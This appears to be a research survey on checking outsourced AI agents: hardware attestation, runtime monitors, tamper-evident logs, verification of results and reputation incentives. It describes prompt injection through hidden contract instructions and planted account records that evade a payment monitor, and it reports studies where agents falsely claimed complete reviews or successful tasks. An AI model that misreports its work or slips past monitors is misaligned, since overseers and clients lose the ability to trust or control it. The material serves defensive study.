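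The first prototype was slow because it ran a compressed Llama 3.1 8B without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The later system by Chantasantitam and colleagues used a GPU with its own protected mode. Hashing and signing added about 12 seconds to an MMLU test run that otherwise took just under eight minutes.

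The result lapses only when something covered by the hash changes, and an agent includes much more than its model. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check before each run that compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions, and blocks the run if any differ. The paper tests this in a simulation without signed hardware reports, and agents further along a chain aren't checked again. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system that puts a fingerprint of an agent's whole software configuration into the agent's messages to other agents. With something similar, the summariser could check the translator before sending it the annex.

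The hash should also cover settings, since Kaplan's experiment showed that switching off a model's reasoning can bring out bad behaviour. But the more the hash covers, the more often changes will invalidate the test result. If every bug fix requires a new test, the vendor has a reason to delay security updates. Automated tests could run again with each release, but tests that need a lawyer's judgement would remain expensive.

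A trusted authority could also publish a list of acceptable hashes, an approach Chantasantitam and colleagues describe as part of property attestation. Several tested versions could then be valid at once. The authority would have to remove versions with newly discovered faults, or a vendor could go back to one of them and still pass the check.

### When the same code behaves differently

The summariser could have the approved hash and still obey an instruction hidden in the supply agreement. Its memory could contain a misleading note from an earlier job, or the outside legal dictionary it consults could change overnight. None of this would alter the measured code. A valid proof doesn't rule out these problems either, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return.

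Some of this variation is avoidable. Schnabl and colleagues start every user's session with empty memory, which would suit a clause summariser but not an agent that has to remember a customer's preferences. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking an agent to demonstrate its current state, such as its context and workload, just before each interaction. This check could catch an agent that had lost access to a tool it advertised, but it would miss the hidden instruction, because the summariser would read that only after passing the check.

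*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore applies attestation to an agent's actions as well as its code. Its system, AEGIS, attests to whether the actions it observes stay within limits derived from the agent's authorised job. For the summariser, this would require a monitor on the vendor's side that could detect which files the agent opened and where it sent them.

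## How can an agent's conduct be checked while it works?

Runtime monitoring means checking an agent's actions while it works. When the agent tries to open a file, send a message or make a payment, the request first goes to a checkpoint, a separate program that compares it with written rules and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person.

The checkpoint has to be outside the agent, on the only route to the agent's tools, so that an instruction hidden in a contract can't change the checkpoint's decisions.

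In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) describe a small language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. In their example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. A transfer to the user's son Bob goes through, but one to a new employee called Bob waits for confirmation. Simpler checks are already in everyday use. According to *ActPlane* (2026), the coding tools Claude Code and Codex can compare each proposed action with fixed text patterns.

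### A payment rule, step by step

Suppose the contract-review agent may buy clause summaries under the rule "no payment before approval, and never above the approved sum". A monitor can enforce this rule with a small state machine that tracks the approved sum, A, and the total paid so far, S.

| State | Event | Monitor's response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | The agent requests a payment | Block it | No approval |
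| No approval | The lawyer approves a sum | Record the sum as A and set S to 0 | Approved |
| Approved | The agent requests a payment x, and S + x ≤ A | Allow it and add x to S | Approved |
| Approved | The agent requests a payment x, and S + x > A | Block it and ask the lawyer | Approved |
| Approved | The approval expires, or the lawyer withdraws it | Delete A | No approval |

The lawyer approves €40. The agent pays €25 for a summary of the main agreement, then requests another €25 for the annexes. A checkpoint that checked each payment separately, looking only for an approval and an amount of €40 or less, would allow both, and the agent would have spent €50. The state machine allows the first payment and blocks the second because the total would exceed €40.

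The part of the rule about the sum is harder to express than the part about approval. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that the basic form of the logic often used for rules about past events can't add up numbers. It can express "no payment without an earlier approval", but a running total needs a richer logic or a counter like S.

The monitor also has to check the total and update it in a single step. If the agent submitted both payments at the same time, the monitor might compare each with S = 0 and allow both. The approval should also name the payee, or a deceptive document could lead the agent to send the €40 to another account.

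### Checking whole sequences

The payment rule is an easy case because the monitor only has to add up payments. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, argue that the same problem affects agents' work generally, since actions that are permissible one at a time can break a rule together. In their example, an agent that manages a 5G network repeatedly lowers the priority of the emergency services' share, without any attack or hidden instruction. Each change passes its own check, but together they cause the network to miss a required recovery time.

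They conclude that monitors should check an agent's trajectory, meaning all its actions in sequence and the changes they cause. They present this as a research agenda and have not built such a monitor, but other researchers have built systems that do part of this monitoring.

Attackers can exploit the same gap. Acharya and Gupta point out that a tool for reading files and a tool for sending email can each be harmless on its own, but an agent that uses one after the other can leak a document.

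*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Google DeepMind, gives an example of a command that is safe at first and dangerous later. An agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor has to allow the first and block the second.

Tether does this by labelling files. It labels the inventory file as sensitive, and any copy the agent makes gets the same label, so a single rule against uploading sensitive files covers every copy. Tether first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back any network requests. It makes the changes permanent only if the rules allow everything the command did.

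Monitors are better at preventing actions than at forcing them. If the summariser must delete the contract after the job, a monitor can't make it do so. Once the deadline passes, the monitor can only report that the contract is still there.

### How well do these systems work?

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that run code, control robots and drive cars. With hand-written rules, it stopped more than 90 per cent of unsafe code and every hazardous robot task. The robot agent completed 54 per cent of safe tasks, down from 59 per cent without the rules. Evaluating a rule's conditions took less than three milliseconds.

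AgentSpec judges one proposed action at a time. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own monitor, which checks the whole sequence of actions so far. They used 152 recorded runs of agents working with downloadable skills, and in 72 of them the agent broke a rule in the skill's instructions.

| Checker | Basis of the decision | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 harmless runs |
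|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | Rules over the whole sequence | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | Rules for each action | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | A list of permitted tool calls | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An AI model's reading of the whole sequence | 48 | 5 |

Li and colleagues chose these runs to test rules about the order of actions and about which file an action used, so the comparison favours VIGIL. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark where a single action is usually enough to reveal a violation, VIGIL caught 99.3 per cent of violations and AgentSpec 96.7 per cent. A client therefore gains most from sequence checks when its rules depend on history, as the payment rule does. VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per run. Nearly all of that time was used by an AI model to translate the skill's instructions into rules, and the check itself took 0.27 seconds.

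Tether also did better than an AI model acting as a monitor. On two sets of computing tasks, it blocked all 344 attacks that it could fully trace and wrongly blocked 4.7 per cent of harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which has an AI model review each action, caught 91.6 per cent of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of harmless runs. When Sistla and colleagues gave Auto Mode the same rules as Tether, its false alarms fell to 3.5 per cent, but it caught only 89.2 per cent of the attacks.

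Tether's perfect score excludes runs that used background programs or databases, whose effects it can't yet follow in detail. It also excludes attacks that a monitor could recognise only by understanding the content. Sistla and colleagues report that, for this reason, no formal monitor can judge 28 per cent of the runs in one set and 22 per cent in the other. A summary that describes a harsh penalty clause as standard would probably belong in this group, because writing it involves no forbidden action.

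Enforcement doesn't always make an agent less useful. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. One rule allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the shop's rules in its instructions and followed them in 93 per cent of ordinary tasks, but in only 24 per cent of those where a simulated customer pushed for something forbidden.

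Their system, Agent-C, raised both figures to 100 per cent. When the model proposes an action that would break a rule, Agent-C makes it propose another. The share of ordinary shop tasks that the agent completed within the rules also rose, from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar benefit from simple checks before each action, which stop errors that would silently corrupt the records a task depends on. With the open model Qwen3-32B, though, Agent-C's checks raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

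How a monitor responds to a violation can matter as much as its ability to detect one. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tested several responses by attacking agents that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, 51.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole job | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
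| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

### Bad rules and missing history

A monitor can only enforce the rules it has. VeriGuard has an AI model write each rule as program code, along with a formal statement of what the code must do. Another program then tries to prove that the code satisfies the statement. The proof can't show that the statement matches what the manufacturer meant, and Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person has to check this.

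AI-written rules are often too broad. In the AgentSpec tests, a rule meant to prevent dangerous spills banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. In the VIGIL tests, a rule about bulk changes to a calendar blocked an agent from moving a single appointment.

A monitor can also miss a violation because it doesn't record everything an agent does. VIGIL records an agent's tool calls but not what happens inside a script. One script saved a file to an archive and deleted the original without the required integrity check in between. VIGIL recorded only that the agent had run a script, so it missed the violation.

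Rules about the order of an agent's actions also need a reliable record of those actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules, such as "no payment without an earlier approval", to recorded runs from AgentDojo. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. None of the recorded runs included an approval, so the rules treated every payment as a violation.

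The researchers then tried a narrower rule on the banking tasks, which flagged a payment only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. An attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line that looked like an account record, which hid 94 per cent of the attacks that the rule would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this, with no loss of detection, by accepting payee details only from a lookup that the agent had actually made.

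The contract-review agent's payment rule has the same weakness. If the monitor reads approvals from the agent's conversation, it could treat a sentence in the supply agreement as the lawyer's consent. The lawyer's approval should therefore reach the monitor through a channel that the agent cannot write to and that carries no text from the documents the agent reads.

### Logs that show tampering

If something goes wrong, the manufacturer will want a record of what the agent did. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each entry, including the time, the agent, the tool, the object and recipient of the action, the source of the data, and the number of the approval that permitted the action. An ordinary log with all these fields is still weak evidence in a dispute, because the company that keeps it can edit it.

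A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by chaining the entries together with hashes. For entry number n, the software computes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If the vendor later changes entry 14, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

The vendor could recompute the whole chain, so somebody else has to hold a copy of a recent hash. The summariser could send the manufacturer a signed copy of the latest hash at the end of every task. The vendor could then no longer alter or remove an earlier entry without causing a mismatch. If the software adds a random value to each entry before hashing it, the manufacturer can't work out the contents from the hash, so the vendor can keep the entries private unless there is a dispute.

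The hash chain protects only what the vendor's software recorded. If the summariser copies the contract and the software doesn't record the copying, every hash will still match. Hardware attestation can help by showing that an approved logging program was running, provided every file operation and network request has to pass through that program.

### What the client can see

The monitors in these experiments could see the agent's tool calls. When the manufacturer hires the clause summariser, only the vendor can see the summariser's tool calls, because A2A's principle of opaque execution lets a remote agent hide its tools and reasoning.

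| Event | Can the manufacturer see it? | Can the vendor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents exchange messages | Yes | Yes |
| The summariser opens an annex in the manufacturer's document store | Yes | Yes |
| The contract-review agent pays the vendor | Yes | Yes |
| The summariser saves a copy of the contract on the vendor's server | No | Yes |
| The summariser sends the contract to another company | No | Yes |

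The manufacturer can enforce the payment rule, because its own agent makes the payments, and it can control access to its document store. It can't enforce a rule against keeping copies of the contract. The vendor could enforce that rule, but might want to break it. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues add that existing enforcement covers single agents, so it is unsuited to violations that arise when several agents interact.

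Some checks need only the messages agents send each other. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed a proxy that sits between two negotiating agents and reads their A2A messages. It returns any message that breaks the rules of the negotiation, such as an offer made out of turn or one that gives away more than there is. It lets odd but legal moves through with a note attached, and it logs everything.

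They tested the idea on a bargain with a known best outcome. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, while the other had the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they get 400 points in total. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but gives them only 300, or 75 per cent of the best result.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. When the agents negotiated in free conversation, their agreements achieved about 76 per cent of the best result, hardly more than an even split would. A fixed format for offers raised this to 83.5 per cent for Llama 4 Scout but made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B. Turning on the proxy then changed the averages very little, from 83.5 to 82.8 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and from 75.8 to 78.2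 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

The proxy did make the smaller model's results more consistent, cutting their standard deviation from 0.152 to 0.083 on a scale where 1 is best. Llama 4 Scout's standard deviation fell from 0.066 to 0.058, a drop small enough to be chance. The researchers didn't measure how much delay the proxy added. A third task, in which three agents had to share out jobs, failed in 23 of 24 trials.

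The researchers knew the best outcome because they had set each agent's values. A proxy between two real companies would not have access to either side's values, so it could check whether the moves were legal but not whether the deal was good.

An auction in the same study shows that an observer who reads only agents' messages can miss large differences in their conduct. The winner paid the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. The item went to the right bidder in every trial with both models, but the winning agent bid its true value in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout and in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. An observer who saw only the bids and the result couldn't have detected this difference.

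### Shared logs, gateways and audit rights

The manufacturer needs the vendor's cooperation to check what the summariser does on the vendor's computers. The vendor could share its log, send the summariser's traffic through an independent gateway, or agree to an audit.

| Remedy | What the manufacturer gains | What it can still miss | Cost to privacy and trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log | A list of the summariser's actions on its task | Actions that the vendor's software didn't record | The log may reveal the vendor's methods, suppliers and other customers |
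| Independent gateway | Enforcement of its rules on outgoing traffic | Copies that stay on the vendor's own computers | The gateway's operator may be able to read the contract |
| Right to audit | An inspection of the logs, software and storage | Anything the vendor deleted or never recorded | An auditor sees confidential material but can keep it from the manufacturer |

A shared log is the cheapest of these if the vendor already keeps one. The vendor can protect some of its secrets by listing only the type of each action and the destination of any data. This would show that the contract went to a translation company, though the vendor may not want customers to know which one. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues note that activity logs for agents are neither standardised nor mandatory, and that they involve trade-offs in privacy and cost. Without a standard, a client that hires agents from ten vendors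 might have to read ten kinds of log.

A gateway is the only one of the three that can prevent a leak. A company that neither side controls would run it, apply the manufacturer's rules and report only violations, so the manufacturer would not see the vendor's methods. But the gateway has to read the traffic to recognise the contract, which exposes the text to another company. If the traffic stays encrypted, the gateway can check where data goes but not what it contains. The gateway also adds delay and a fee, and it works only if the vendor has no other route to the internet.

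An audit can reveal more than a log or a gateway, but it usually happens after the damage is done. It is also expensive, and a small customer may not have the bargaining power to demand one. Audits work better with a tamper-evident log. If the manufacturer has received a signed hash after every task, the vendor can't alter old entries undetected before the auditor arrives.

For its most sensitive contracts, the manufacturer could ask to run the summariser on its own computers, where its own monitor could block any attempt to send the contract elsewhere. The vendor would have to hand over software it wanted to keep secret, or at least run it inside protected hardware that the manufacturer can't read. Many vendors would probably refuse to do this for a small order.

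For routine contracts, a signed hash after every task and a right to audit after a suspected leak seem a reasonable minimum. They place little burden on the vendor and reveal nothing about its methods unless there is a dispute. The manufacturer would still depend on the vendor's software to record what the summariser did.

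## Can a client trust the work that comes back?

The clause summariser might return its summaries and say that it read the whole supply agreement. The manufacturer can't see what the summariser opened, so it has to judge both the summaries and that statement from the file it received.

A wrong summary may look good. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) imagines an agent that runs on a small, cheap model and writes fluent legal prose but mixes up which company must compensate the other. Mittal calls a result like this, which shows no sign of error, "confident-wrong". The example is hypothetical, but researchers have now measured how often real agents misreport their work.

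### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents long but feasible reviewing jobs and compared each agent's report with the files it had opened. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a decision on whether to release payment software (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a planning brief for a software team (519).

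Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each of the twelve did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The files for every task were short enough for each proprietary model to take in at once. The instructions put no pressure on the agents to finish and included a request to report how they had scoped the review.

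The researchers recorded everything each agent's tools returned. They counted a file as touched if the agent, or a subagent it had started, received at least one line that appeared in no other file. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. Each task also contained one to four planted defects, such as a disabled fraud alarm.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
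|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left files unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. That share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading without stating anything false. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had looked inside only 136.

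Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The comparison pools tasks of different difficulty, which may explain part of the difference. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete at least warned their users, but they missed even more defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to spot.

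Even a model that opened the file could miss an error in it. In some runs, a model given a single faulty proof to approve restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. A clause summariser could fail in the same way by describing the standard version of a clause when the contract contains an unusual one.

These figures come from coding agents on five file reviews, so they don't estimate how often a clause summariser skips pages. The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. The measure of reading is lenient because a file counts as read if the agent reads one line of it. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the lines. The AI judge gave the same verdict eight times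 out of eight in 91.1 per cent of the incomplete runs, but that doesn't show the verdicts were correct.

### Requiring agents to delegate

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600, using three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models on the same five tasks.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
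| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among the incomplete reviews | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |

Delegation improved the reviews, and there were fewer misleading reports because fewer reviews were incomplete. But honest admissions fell from 66 to 12, perhaps because the main agent may lack information about what its subagents skipped. The experiment didn't test this explanation, though Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

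The researchers could detect all this because they had the full record of each run, including the subagents' work, and knew which files each task contained. A client of an opaque remote agent has only the final report, so it can't tell whether an agent that claims to have read all 240 files opened all of them or just one.

Agents also report changes they never made. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of customer-service agents and checked their claims against the final state of the database. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline runs and 47 per cent of failed retail runs, but only 3 per cent of failed telecom runs. The telecom rate may be lower because a simulated customer could check whether the agent's changes had worked, although Advani cautions that more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause.

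### Five ways to check a result

The manufacturer can check the summaries without seeing how the summariser made them, since it has the original contract.

| Check | In the contract example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable conditions | A program confirms that every numbered clause has a summary and that every sum in a summary appears in the clause | A summary that reverses the meaning |
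| Spot checks | A lawyer compares 20 randomly chosen summaries with the contract | Rare errors |
| Evidence for each claim | The summariser quotes the line behind each statement | Anything the summariser left out |
| Re-execution | An agent does the job again, and the client compares the results | Errors that recur |
| A second agent's opinion | Another agent reads the contract and looks for mistakes in the summaries | Errors that both agents make |

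Machine-checkable conditions cost almost nothing once somebody has written them, so the contract-review agent can apply them to every result.

A spot check is more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. Suppose the agreement has 200 clauses and a lawyer checks 20 summaries at random. If 40 summaries are wrong, the lawyer has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only four are wrong, the chance falls to about 35 per cent. Spot checks would expose an agent that skipped most of the contract, but would probably miss a single misread liability cap. The lawyer should choose the clauses after the summaries arrive, so the vendor can't predict which ones will be checked.

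Evidence makes a claim quicker to check, but somebody still has to check it. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a checker called Sauron that fetches the cited source before it accepts any claim. It compares exact values mechanically and sends looser claims to an AI model that is given only the claim and the cited passage, so earlier reasoning can't affect its judgment. In the paper's worked example, an agent's saved report gives a spending total of $1,147, while the account data the agent had retrieved shows $1,832.48.

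Sanayei and colleagues tested checkers on 100 personal-assistant jobs with 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. They scored how well each checker found unmet requirements using F1, which combines precision and completeness. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a checker that read only the agent's final reply scored 0.65. One that could also inspect the files the agent left behind scored 0.92, and Sauron, which also had the record of the agent's actions, scored 0.96 for about $3 per job. Another checker with the same access as Sauron scored only 0.52, so design matters as well as access. This is fairly encouraging for the manufacturer, which already has the contract and the summaries and may not need the vendor's records to catch most errors.

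Citations can be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that only 53.2 per cent of the laws they cited were correct. Most of the incorrect citations were to real laws that didn't support the claim. Those models worked from memory, so an agent with the contract in front of it should do better. In Ahuja's *The Checking Problem* (2026), about 93 per cent of the passages that AI tools quoted in summaries of real financial filings appeared in the filing.

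Checking citations won't reveal that an agent skipped a clause, because the agent made no claim about that clause. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) therefore recommends fixing the full set of items in advance so that gaps are visible. The manufacturer could send a numbered list of clauses with the contract and reject any result that doesn't account for all of them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a signed receipt for every tool call, which exposes calls that an agent invented or left out of its report. With a remote agent, though, the vendor's software would issue the receipts.

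Re-execution works best for tasks such as calculations, where the same input should always produce the same output. AI agents usually vary from run to run. When Ahuja ran the same tasks three times at fixed settings, the answers agreed exactly for 99 per cent of items extracted from fund documents, but for only 53 per cent of items in comparisons of several documents. Disagreements show the client which items to check, but agreement is weaker evidence because an agent can make the same mistake each time.

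A client can easily ask a second agent to check the work, but its judgement can be poor. Advani asked five AI models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept the claims in confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Asking an agent to check its own work may not help much either. In Ahuja's tests, a self-checking pass more than doubled the time taken but produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

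### Voting and shared mistakes

The manufacturer could instead ask several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents each answer 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the contract correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

If three agents each answer 85 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote would raise accuracy to about 94 per cent. Accuracy stays at 85 per cent if all three err on the same questions.

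Recent evidence is closer to the second case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Of the three studies' tasks, the multiple-choice legal questions used by Manrique and colleagues are the closest to contract review.

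| Study | Models voting | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 92% on average | 93.3% |
| Kohli | 9 | 71.8% for the best | 72.0% |
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 | 90.5% for the best | 84.3% |

If their errors had been independent, the three models in the first row would have reached about 98 per cent. Kohli calculates that the nine in the second row would have reached about 94 per cent. In the legal test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

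Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. The three models in Hossain and colleagues' test, each from a different company, had an error correlation of 0.56. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 for forecasts by older models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Better models may share more of their mistakes, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

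Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models. After allowing for chance, the pairs whose writing differed most in structure shared about half as many failures as the most similar pairs. A client could use such a measure to pick a second model, but this would be harder with remote agents, because two vendors may be renting the same model without telling their customers.

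Agreement between models is still some evidence that they are right. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, well above their overall 72 per cent but far below the 99.99 per cent that independent voters would reach. The manufacturer could sensibly send every disagreement to a lawyer, but it shouldn't treat a unanimous answer as proven.

### The cost of checking

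Any check that needs a lawyer reduces the benefit of hiring an agent. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues estimated this cost for 220 professional tasks. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI model's version. GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than the experts, or in roughly 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work 39 per cent of the time. If an expert reviews every result and redoes the other 61 per cent, the average time is:

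4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The 90-fold gain shrinks to 1.12-fold, or 1.39-fold if the expert keeps asking the model to try again. These figures somewhat understate GPT-5's usefulness, because many of the results that graders liked less were still usable. Newer models' work would also need less redoing. But Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that review alone limits the gain. Even if GPT-5's work were always good enough, the gain would be only 3.6-fold.

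The ratio of checking to doing varies widely between tasks. The table gives rough estimates for work that the manufacturer might delegate.

| Work | How to check it | Cost compared with doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| A program for which the client already has tests | Run the tests | Very low |
| The payment date in a contract | Read the cited line | Low |
| A translated annex | Have a bilingual reader compare the two texts | Moderate to high |
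| A statement that no clause allows early termination | Read the whole contract | Nearly the same |
| Advice on whether a penalty clause is reasonable | Have a lawyer analyse the clause | Nearly the same |

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that a brief response can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. The main difficulty is often the expertise that checking requires. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) gives the example of a statistical analysis, where judging whether the method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing it. In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), verification also costs more the longer feedback takes to arrive. A bad contract summary, for example, might cause no visible trouble until a dispute years later.

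Agents can make their work easier to check. Ahuja estimates that a reviewer must inspect all the output of a tool that states no confidence, but only 49 per cent if the tool cites its sources and states its confidence in each item. This partial checking worked in 17 of 20 configurations when the reviewer accepted errors in 1 per cent of items. It would probably work less well for the clause summariser, because stated confidence was almost useless for telling right from wrong in Ahuja's summarising task.

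Whether to check at all depends on the stakes. In Lijo's simple model, checking pays if the agent's error rate is above:

q = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error when there is one, R is the time to fix it, and c is the time lost if it gets through. If these are 5, 10 and 600 minutes, checking saves time unless the agent errs in fewer than 0.85 per cent of jobs. By the rule of three, establishing that the error rate is that low takes about 350 fully checked jobs with no errors. If a missed liability cap would lead to 100 hours of work instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 0.08 per cent, and the number of error-free jobs needed rises to about 3,600.

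Misplaced trust can remove the benefit of a reviewer. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs, so it doesn't show how a human lawyer would behave.

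For the supply agreement, the manufacturer could run the automatic checks on every summary and have a lawyer read the original liability, termination and payment clauses in full, plus a random sample of the rest. This would take much less time than reading the whole contract, but it could still miss a liability cap that the other side had put under an unrelated heading such as "Notices".

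## Can reputation and money at risk replace inspection?

Having a lawyer read the riskiest clauses costs the manufacturer money on every contract. The manufacturer could check less if the vendor stood to lose more from bad work than it could gain. The vendor might lose the reputation that brings in customers, or forfeit a deposit when its agent fails.

### Why honest vendors may earn nothing for quality

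In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, called lemons, so they offer a price based on average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they stop selling. Average quality then falls, and the price falls with it.

Mittal applies this model to agent cards, because a client sees an agent's claim but not how often the agent is right. Suppose a careful summariser costs its vendor $6 per contract to run and a careless one costs $1. Clients would pay $9 for the careful one and $3 for the careless one if they could tell them apart. If they can't, and there are equal numbers of each, they might offer $6 for either. The careful vendor then makes no profit and the careless one makes $5. Vendors stop spending on quality, and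 the price drops to $3 once clients realise this.

Mittal proves that when claims are free and nobody can verify them, they carry no information, because a bad agent can always copy a good agent's card. The proof assumes that clients learn nothing from experience. A manufacturer that used the same summariser every week would notice some of its errors and could stop hiring it, so the model fits one-off hires best.

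One of economists' three standard remedies is a costly signal, a claim that is harder for a bad seller to make than for a good one. Mittal suggests that an agent's card should give its measured accuracy, such as 91 per cent on a named test, along with the software version, the document length at which accuracy starts to fall, and an expiry date. The evidence has to be reproducible, or the vendor could invent the number.

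Another remedy is for clients to screen agents, either by giving them tasks with known answers or by requiring an outside evaluator's attestation. Mittal wants evaluators to publish test records that anyone can rerun, so that clients can catch a dishonest evaluator. But vendors can prepare for a published test.

The last remedy is reputation, a record of past results that makes today's bad work reduce tomorrow's income.

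### How large does the penalty have to be?

Mittal calls the gain from a successful overclaim g. A good agent pays c_H to pass the screening, and a bad agent pays an extra c on top of that. Good and bad agents will advertise themselves truthfully if:

c_H ≤ g and c_H + c > g

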